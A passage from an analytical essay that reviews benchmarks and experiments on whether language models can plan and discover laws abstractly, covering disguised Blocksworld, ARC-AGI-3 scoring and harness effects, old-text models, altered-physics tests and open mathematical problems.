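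*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) argues that disguised action names test symbol manipulation, whereas the claims about language models concern planning in natural language. It therefore gives objects random names but keeps the original action names. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can run a hospital schedule. It is less helpful here, because disguised action names test whether a model can plan in a domain it knows only from a description.

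Recent results on the disguised problems differ a lot between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% without help on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed Blocksworld's vocabulary, and one language model's success fell from 67.5% with all the usual words to 40.0% with none of them. The model still attempted every problem, but it more often wrote malformed or illegal actions.

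The gap that Kambhampati's group found still exists, but not in all language models. The models with near-perfect scores might be planning from the rules they are given, or they might be recognising Blocksworld under the strange words and using what they know about blocks. Recognising a familiar structure in this way still takes some abstraction, and the planetary argument requires the same ability when a network applies "resource" to a planet's energy. But it wouldn't help with a structure that nobody had written about.

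### Larger puzzles

Another way to get beyond memorised answers is to make a puzzle bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave models four kinds of puzzle: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, river crossings and a blocks puzzle. The researchers added disks, checkers, travellers or blocks, and compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3.

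On small puzzles, the plain models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had room to write more. The researchers took these results as signs of a fundamental limit.

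But occasional errors in long solutions could produce the same collapse. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves the 7-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, also objected that listing every move for a large tower can take more text than a model can produce in one answer. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens. The paper argued that models sometimes stop because they recognise this limit. It also objected that some of the larger river crossings had no solution. Six pairs of travellers can't cross under the puzzle's rules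 in a boat that holds three, but the scoring program still marked models wrong for not solving this puzzle.

The comment also argues that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a much shorter Blocksworld plan can require search. It recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a program that prints the moves, so that the test measures understanding rather than the ability to write out a long answer. A program would avoid the limit on output, but this one is in many textbooks, so a model might well write it from memory. The Tower of Hanoi is therefore probably a bad puzzle for telling planning from memory.

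Later tests don't support a fixed limit on size. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used tasks from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, more than Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner. In two domains whose plans repeat the same few actions, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did at least as well as every classical planner tested.

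Size remains an obstacle, since Gemini failed on 11 of the Blocksworld tasks, but models now fail at much larger sizes than before. Weaker models still did worse when the tasks were disguised. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, solved 20 of the competition tasks in ordinary wording and none in disguise.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Disguised and enlarged puzzles still have familiar structures. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, instead use puzzles that their designers invented for the purpose.

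Each task in the first version of ARC, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20% for five years. The second version, from 2025, kept the format but required solvers to combine several rules in one task.

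Neither version tests planning directly, because the solver gives a single answer rather than choosing a series of actions. A high score also doesn't require broad knowledge. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. That network is smaller than the one Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits, but its score was close to the 37.6% that ARC Prize (2025) recorded a year earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model.

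The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a few actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations and 55 that it keeps for a competition. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player discovered on earlier ones. People with no instructions have solved every game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

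To win, a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess its goal and plan how to reach it. This comes closer to abstract planning than anything else in this section, because the rules themselves are new. But players learn the rules by acting and get some practice on the early levels, so the game doesn't test planning from a description alone. Disguised Blocksworld is a purer test of that, because it gives the rules and allows no practice.

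ARC-AGI-3 also tests planning and discovery together, so a model may score low only because it never found out what the buttons do. *DiG-bench* (2026) separates the two by running its own games both with and without the rules supplied. One game remained unbeaten even with the rules supplied, so discovering them can't have been the only difficulty.

### How the games are scored

The score rewards players who need few actions. If a model completes the first k of a game's L levels, its score for the game is

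Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l × min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l

where hₗ is the number of actions in the human baseline for level l and aₗ is the number the model took. Later levels count for more, and the score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

In a game with five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions, a model might complete the first three in 20, 25 and 40 actions and then get stuck. It would earn 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.03 points out of 15, or 20%. A player who finished all five levels but took twice the baseline number of actions on each would score only 25%. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

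Every leading model scored below 1% in March because it failed to finish most levels, not because of the squaring. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that ARC Prize planned to stop models after five times the human number of actions. Under that limit, a model that finished every level would score at least 4%, however inefficiently it played.

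ARC Prize has apparently adjusted its scoring since launch, when The Decoder reported that the score for each level was capped at 1 and that the second-best of ten people set the baseline. In September, ARC Prize described the baseline as the median player. Comparisons of scores over several months are therefore approximate.

### From under 1% to 100%

The scores rose very quickly. Most tests used ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long histories.

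| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score is the highest that The Decoder reported at launch, and the standard scores for October and November come from Faisal's report. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the figure is too high for the standard harness.

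*Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (The Decoder, 2026) describes ARC Prize's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out how the whole game worked, or they mistook a new game for a familiar one.

By contrast, ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), found that Astra kept notes in an algebra-like shorthand it had invented. One note recorded a plan to lengthen one coloured mechanism to 3, shorten another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. Other notes recorded what each button did, or where the player was and what it was carrying. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

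This is good evidence that Astra builds a model of each game and plans with it. A system that relied only on reflexes would have trouble beating people at games it had never seen, and Astra writes down its intended moves before making them. But nobody has reported an equivalent of the editing test, in which a researcher would change a rule in Astra's notes and see whether its next moves followed the false rule. The notes could also be an inaccurate record of how Astra chooses its moves.

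### What the harness contributes

Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, though its weights were the same. This clearly shows that a score can jump sharply without any new mechanism in the network.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its past moves and its brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much.

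A team at Duke University wrote a harness by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game with the harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The programmers had done most of the planning that succeeded on the first game.

The adapter is different because it contains no search routine and no knowledge of the games. It mainly gives the model a memory of its own reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the test. On this reasoning, the 99.9% better measures what Astra can do, while the 62.7% is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two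 scores came from different harnesses.

The adapter's effect also suggests that forgetting their earlier reasoning had held the models back. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort, so more reasoning per move didn't make up for the forgetting. AdA's success at new games also depended on being able to look back at particular earlier moments. If memory was the main obstacle, some of the low scores earlier in 2026 are weak evidence about whether those models could plan.

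In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and then one to check its predictions against what happened. Ordinary search programs did much of the planning, and each worked for only one game. But Astra wrote them after encountering the game, so the general ability would be in deciding what to write. This is rather like Ruthenis's description of general intelligence as something that builds narrow tools for each new domain, though it doesn't require an all-or-nothing threshold.

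### Training on similar games

ARC Prize doesn't release its evaluation games, so a model can't have memorised their solutions. But developers have known what such games look like since March 2026, and they could have generated thousands of similar ones and trained models on them. A hidden game would then be a new example of a kind of task the model had already practised, much as new games were for AdA.

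The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), considers this plausible for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic finished after the format became public, although there is no direct evidence of what data Anthropic used. The article compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5% according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026). On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less and only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.

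In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games. We would expect the same pattern if the narrow-training argument were right, and Ruthenis would expect it from a model that has many stored modules but can't make a new one. Still, this is one small benchmark, and we can't draw conclusions from it about Astra or later models.

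Even if developers trained on such games, high scores would still show some ability, because the hidden games differ from one another and a model has to find the rules of each. But the test games would be much closer to the training data than a person new to them would assume, and whether success counts as abstract planning depends on how far apart the two are. Outsiders can't measure that distance without knowing the training data.

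### Reading the fast rise

Even on the standard harness, scores rose from 0.37% to 81% in eight months, which could suggest a new mechanism. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change. It also observes an almost binary pattern in the leading models, which usually play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game. ARC Prize had expected that models able to win would still need more exploration than people.

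Its results page appears to show a similar division between models. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores for models listed from 7 October to 20 November are either above 97% or below 6%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Ruthenis's threshold would produce a gap like this.

But on the standard harness the leading models' scores are spread out, with Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Much of the gap may therefore come from the adapter, which lifts them all close to the maximum. The design of the games also exaggerates small differences. A model has to finish each level to reach the next, later levels count for more, and halving the number of actions quadruples the credit for a level, up to a limit. If a model gradually got better at working out rules, its score would rise little for a long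 time and then a great deal at once.

The same considerations weaken the case for a difference of degree, which is that successive models had broadly the same kind of training and their scores on the standard harness rose through 7.8%, 30% and 63%. Several companies built these models with different data, and an average over 55 games can rise smoothly even if a model's approach to each game changes abruptly. The new scores rule out the claim that language models can't plan in games whose rules they have to discover, but they don't show whether the models plan through a new mechanism or through better use of the ones they had.

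ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 also has limits. Its games are deterministic, and each has a preset goal and a known solution. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

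## Problems with no answer to copy

In the 2023 discussion of Ruthenis's essay, Shah suggested a test for general intelligence. A developer would remove everything about a scientific field from a model's training data, then give the trained model the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it reinvented the field. His example was complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Ruthenis agreed that such tests would be useful.

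Complexity theory grew partly out of practical problems, such as finding the shortest tour through many cities, for which nobody could find a fast method. An experimenter could show a model several of these problems, along with the failed attempts, and ask why they are so hard. A good answer requires a new concept. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp found that, for many such problems, a fast method for any one would give fast methods for all the others. Much of the later theory builds on that idea.

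A model could solve most of the earlier puzzles with concepts it already had. In Shah's test, it must form a new concept and build on it, which people who believe in a difference in kind doubt networks can do. On Ruthenis's account, a model with no stored module for the field would combine familiar ideas and get no further. On cfoster0's account, it should succeed if it has enough neighbouring concepts, and it would have many, since time and memory are resources in the everyday sense. Shah would presumably expect partial successes that improve from one model to the next.

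A developer could make the test finer by removing a field from the training data in pieces. One model's data could lack one of Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism, another's could lack two, and so on, and each model could then run experiments. If the models' success at recovering the missing equations declined steadily as more were removed, that would fit a difference of degree. If they recovered only what followed from the remaining equations, that would fit Ruthenis's view better.

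Leakage could easily spoil the result, because ideas from complexity theory also appear in programming manuals and explanations of encryption. A filter that looks for the field's vocabulary would miss a forum post advising against looking for a fast exact method, even though that advice reveals a lot. The experimenter also knows which early problems turned out to matter, so even the choice of problems is a hint.

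Disguising the question takes less work than changing the training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without their technical terms. But a model that has read about a discovery may recognise it in other words, just as it may recognise Blocksworld when the blocks are described as "envying" one another.

### Stopping at a date

Removing everything written after a certain date from training data is easier than removing everything about a subject. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test with a date cutoff at a conference in New Delhi. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes training a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. In remarks quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said he would consider a system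 that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

His colleague Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack the necessary mechanism, which is abduction, the invention of new explanations. They are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and are rapidly mastering deduction (working out the consequences of assumptions). The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that Zahavy thinks language models can choose between known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but can't invent a cause for which language has no template.

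Zahavy's reason is that these systems learn by reducing errors, and Einstein had hardly any error to reduce. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century (Science 2.0, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, 2026), which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI that learns by reducing errors would also have proposed a planet.

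This is a clear argument for a difference in kind, but it doesn't distinguish how a network learns from what it can do afterwards. Gradient descent needs an error to follow, but a trained model reasoning about a problem in its input doesn't, and it could look for contradictions between theories instead. Einstein had such a contradiction to work on, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print by 1911. Adding a planet was also sensible, since astronomers had found Neptune that way in 1846.

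Hassabis's test is easier than it sounds because its cutoff is 1911. Zahavy identifies Einstein's leap as the thought that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Einstein had that thought in 1907, and by 1911 he had published two papers that used the resulting principle. The training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could include both. Zahavy grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, so passing the test would not clearly refute Zahavy's claim. A 1906 cutoff would test that claim better. Failure would be weak evidence at either date, because nearly every physicist alive at the time also failed, and planning a flight to a planet requires much less than inventing a theory of gravity.

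The test requires a model trained only on old texts. Asking a modern model to pretend that it's 1911 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

### Models trained on old texts

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines someone in ancient Greece giving a very clever AI all human knowledge and asking it how to land on the Moon. He thinks it would answer that landing is impossible because the Moon is a god. His example applies the narrow-training argument to text. But Greek writers disagreed about the Moon, and Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that it was made of earth. A model trained on all their writings would have more than one view to reason from.

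The existing models are still weak. TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's project described in the same article, was trained on 90 gigabytes of text published in London between 1800 and 1875, and it often writes incoherently. The largest model of this type in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). For comparison, its developers trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages. Talkie was about as good as the modern model at basic language understanding and numeracy but scored lower on knowledge questions. About half of that gap disappeared when the developers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

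Talkie's cutoff is too late to test whether it could rediscover either theory of relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They report no rediscovery so far. Their closest result is in computer programming, which is far from anything people wrote about in 1930. They showed models trained on old texts a few example Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test.

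The models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins, and every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For the best solution, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the function that moves it back by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that gets 100 attempts could also make a one-character change by luck. Scores rose slowly and steadily with the amount of training computation, as people who believe in a difference of degree would expect. However, the tasks are still too easy to involve planning.

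Levine and colleagues' model, talkie, is contaminated with later facts, although they say that models trained on old texts are free of contamination by construction. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger one has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later material can get in through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that modern editors added to old books. Older transcription software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently as it would from human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. Newer software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation.

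Researchers can measure some of this leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, and the paper notes that a correct answer about an earlier event may also have come from a later book. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures how well a model trained on classical Chinese predicts historical annals that scholars compiled after its cutoff. The predictions get gradually worse for later years, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of the model's training data stop in 1820.

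These checks work for events with dates, but ideas are harder to trace. A single stray footnote about curved space could ruin Hassabis's experiment, though one about the war would make little difference to most experiments. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on physics texts from before 1900. Its developer started again from a stricter base model because the standard one had been trained on some later data. The final stage, reinforcement learning for discovery, may also let in modern knowledge. If the judge that rewards the model's ideas draws on modern physics, the rewards could steer the model towards it.

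So far, the models whose training data researchers know best are too weak for a serious test, but that could change. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Two stars under an altered law

Researchers can also leave the known answer in the training data and change the world so that the answer is wrong. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does this with gravity, and is probably the closest existing test of the planetary argument for systems that already have concepts of cause and resource.

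The agents are language models that can run Python programs. Each agent studies a simulated pair of stars and has to answer a question about them, such as one star's mass or maximum speed. It can request the stars' positions at any 100 moments, up to ten at a time, so it can use earlier observations to choose later ones. The benchmark has 50 questions and 16 simulations, which combine into 206 tasks. Six of its scenarios depart from real physics. In three of these, a drag force shrinks the orbit. In the other three, gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r^(2+α), and the agent must find α, which is zero under Newton's law.

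Suppose α is 0.03. Doubling the distance then weakens the force by a factor of 2^2.03, or about 4.08, instead of 4. To find α, the agent can measure the stars' acceleration at two distances, r and 2r, and calculate

α = log₂(acceleration at r / acceleration at 2r) − 2

Koblischke and colleagues accept any answer within 70% of the true one, here from 0.009 to 0.051. Getting an answer in that range still requires knowing the ratio to within about 1.5%. They ask for α rather than the whole exponent because an agent could get within 70% of 2.03 by assuming Newton's law.

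An agent that continues ellipses, as the Keplerian orbit network did, would go wrong here. With α at 0.03, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about 5.5° each revolution, so the path never closes. The agent has to work from accelerations, and measuring one takes at least three positions close together. Spreading 100 observations evenly over about ten orbits leaves them too far apart. An expert method had an error of more than 1,000% with those observations, compared with 1.7% with 70 carefully planned ones.

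| Model | Correct with up to 100 observations | Correct with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 36.1% |

The first column even has looser standards for some tasks, so choosing observations was clearly hard for these models. With all the data, o4-mini repeatedly found the exponent in every altered-gravity task, but it couldn't do so consistently when its observations were limited. On average it used only 33 of the 100 observations it was allowed, and the other models used fewer. Koblischke and colleagues found that agents tended to stop as soon as they had a plausible answer.

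Luck also affected the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice looked for a star's highest speed with 40 observations. In one run it recorded when the star was moving fastest, looked more closely around those times and came within 2% of the answer. In the other it kept no such record, searched where the star was slow and was wrong by 45%. Since the same model planned well in one run, its failure in the other is easier to explain as unreliable planning than as a missing mechanism.

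Other mistakes look like habits from textbook exercises. Agents often assumed that the stars' centre of mass was at the origin and not drifting, or gave a star a mass of one gram without measuring it. GPT-4o made up a mass in 33% of its wrong solutions and 5% of its correct ones. Exercises usually put the centre of mass at the origin, so we would expect that assumption from the narrow-training argument, even in models trained on text about almost everything.

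Koblischke and colleagues say that textbooks and papers on pairs of orbiting bodies rarely, if ever, discuss such laws. Yet in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's drift by raising the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016, and Isaac Newton worked out how orbits would turn under other powers of the distance. A model trained on enough physics may well have learned that people adjust the exponent. Ruthenis could describe o4-mini's success as filling in a blank in a stored formula.

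### Altered laws in twelve areas of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) turns 12 known laws from different areas of physics into 108 altered ones by replacing exponents or operations, for example a square with a cube or addition with multiplication. It also adjusts the units of each law's constant so that the altered law still makes physical sense. An easy law is one or two changes away from the original, and medium and hard laws each add one or two more.

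The agent chooses the inputs to an experiment, such as a mass and a distance, and sees the output. In the simplest tasks, the output comes directly from the altered law. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, and the agent has to work backwards through other equations given in the prompt. There are 324 tasks. An answer is correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of its constants.

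| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| o4-mini | 88.9% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

GPT-4.1 and the two other models that don't reason at length all scored below 10% overall. When the law stood alone, moving it further from the textbook version made almost no difference to GPT-5's score. If GPT-5 had been looking for the nearest familiar formula, its score should have fallen more. It had much more trouble with the larger systems, where it had to keep track of several equations at once.

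Tiny random measurement errors, the smallest Zheng and colleagues tried, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16%. As the errors grew, the model found the correct law less often, but its formulas predicted the results almost as well as before. Networks trained only on orbits also predicted well without learning the correct law.

Access to a Python interpreter raised GPT-4.1's overall score from 5.8% to 18.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9% and GPT-5's slightly. Zheng and colleagues think the interpreter helped weaker models with arithmetic, whereas stronger models used it to fit a formula to their data and accepted one that was good enough. They describe the evidence for this as suggestive.

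In another test, *LLM-SRBench*, the best system found the correct equation in only 31.5% of 239 problems, some of which were known laws in unusual forms. All these results are from 2025, and GPT-5 is now an old model. Researchers have since used NewtonBench with newer models, though not always in its harder form. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), for instance, runs it on data without measurement errors.

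NewtonBench also reveals part of the answer because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes, the agent knows from the start which variables matter, something Kepler did not know. Several newer tests withhold more information or limit access to it. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places agents in simulated rooms with movable balls. Each room but one breaks a single law of ordinary physics. The normal room is a control, since an agent that reports a strange law there is inventing it. In *MaD Physics* (2026), which covers three areas of physics, better observations cost more.

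The planetary argument also requires comparing launch dates after finding a law. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) comes closer to that by scoring how well a system predicts the results of interventions it hasn't tried, instead of checking its formula. A further test would have an agent discover an altered law of gravity and then fly a spacecraft somewhere under it. An inverse-cube law would be a good choice because a spacecraft in a circular orbit that sped up even slightly would drift outwards forever, whereas under Newton's law a small burn would put it on an ellipse that returns. An agent that found the right formula but planned from its memory of Newtonian orbits could therefore lose its spacecraft.

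### Unsolved problems in mathematics

An experimenter who alters a law knows the answer, but nobody knows the answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics. A model therefore can't have memorised a solution unless someone published one that the experts missed.

Many attempts to solve open problems with AI have used questions left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, some famous and others that few people ever tried. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published 68 unsolved Erdős problems as part of its FrontierMath tests, and AI systems solved two of them within a fixed budget. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that systems at Google DeepMind solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Epoch's figure is easier to interpret than DeepMind's because we know how many problems the systems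 failed to solve.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Like DeepMind's solutions, many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check those by hand. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

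Correct proofs of open problems are strong evidence against the idea that language models only retrieve what they have read, but much weaker evidence about how the models find the proofs. The models could be searching deeply through memorised patterns, as Yudkowsky described, or combining known methods, as Ruthenis would expect. A computer check can't distinguish either of these from using a new concept, because it establishes only that each step follows. Mathematicians might be able to tell by reading the proofs to see whether any introduce definitions that later proofs, by people or by the model, use.

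As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, outsiders can't tell how far these problems are from the models' training, which may have included huge numbers of proofs that a computer can check. "Unsolved" means that no person has found a solution, which may be because the problem needs a new idea or because no expert has spent a month on it.

Physics has no quick check of this kind. According to IO+, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed a new approach to quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens of input and output, and published it as an 83-page preprint in November 2026. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the theory turns out to be correct, it will be hard to say which of its ideas came from the model.

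### Longer projects

A model has more chances to go wrong in a project that takes days than in answering a single question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, which it calls the model's time horizon. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above that because it has too few tasks that long.

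Fewer mistakes of the same kind could explain this growth, as in Sinha and colleagues' calculation for long tasks. If so, the chance of a fatal mistake per minute of human work would have fallen from about 18% to about 0.3% as the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214. Models might equally have learned to notice and repair their mistakes, or to plan further ahead, and we can't tell from the horizon alone which explanation is right.

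Many tasks in such tests also have a clear goal that a program can check, but research often doesn't. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that when he and his colleagues reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers to physics tests, they found that the model had made a real physics error in only 12. Most of the rest had been marked wrong because of problems with the questions or the marking. But Sous thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, and he says it isn't clear yet whether AI can do research from start to finish.

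Kirgis and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, so there was no published answer to copy. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

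In an independent evaluation cited by IO+, 42% of the experiments run by an older system, Sakana's AI Scientist, failed because of coding errors. By 2026 agents could carry out the steps of a project much more reliably, but they still had trouble producing research that experts would accept. They may lack an ability, as Zahavy would say, or they may lack practice, since a developer can reward working code automatically but needs an expert to judge whether a result is worth having.

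Two projects are too few to decide between these explanations, and the judges may have been stricter because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A larger study could hide which results came from agents and include some by researchers who had not seen the original papers. The judges could also mark where each project went wrong, since choosing a poor experiment and misreading a good one need different remedies, and only the first is a failure of planning.
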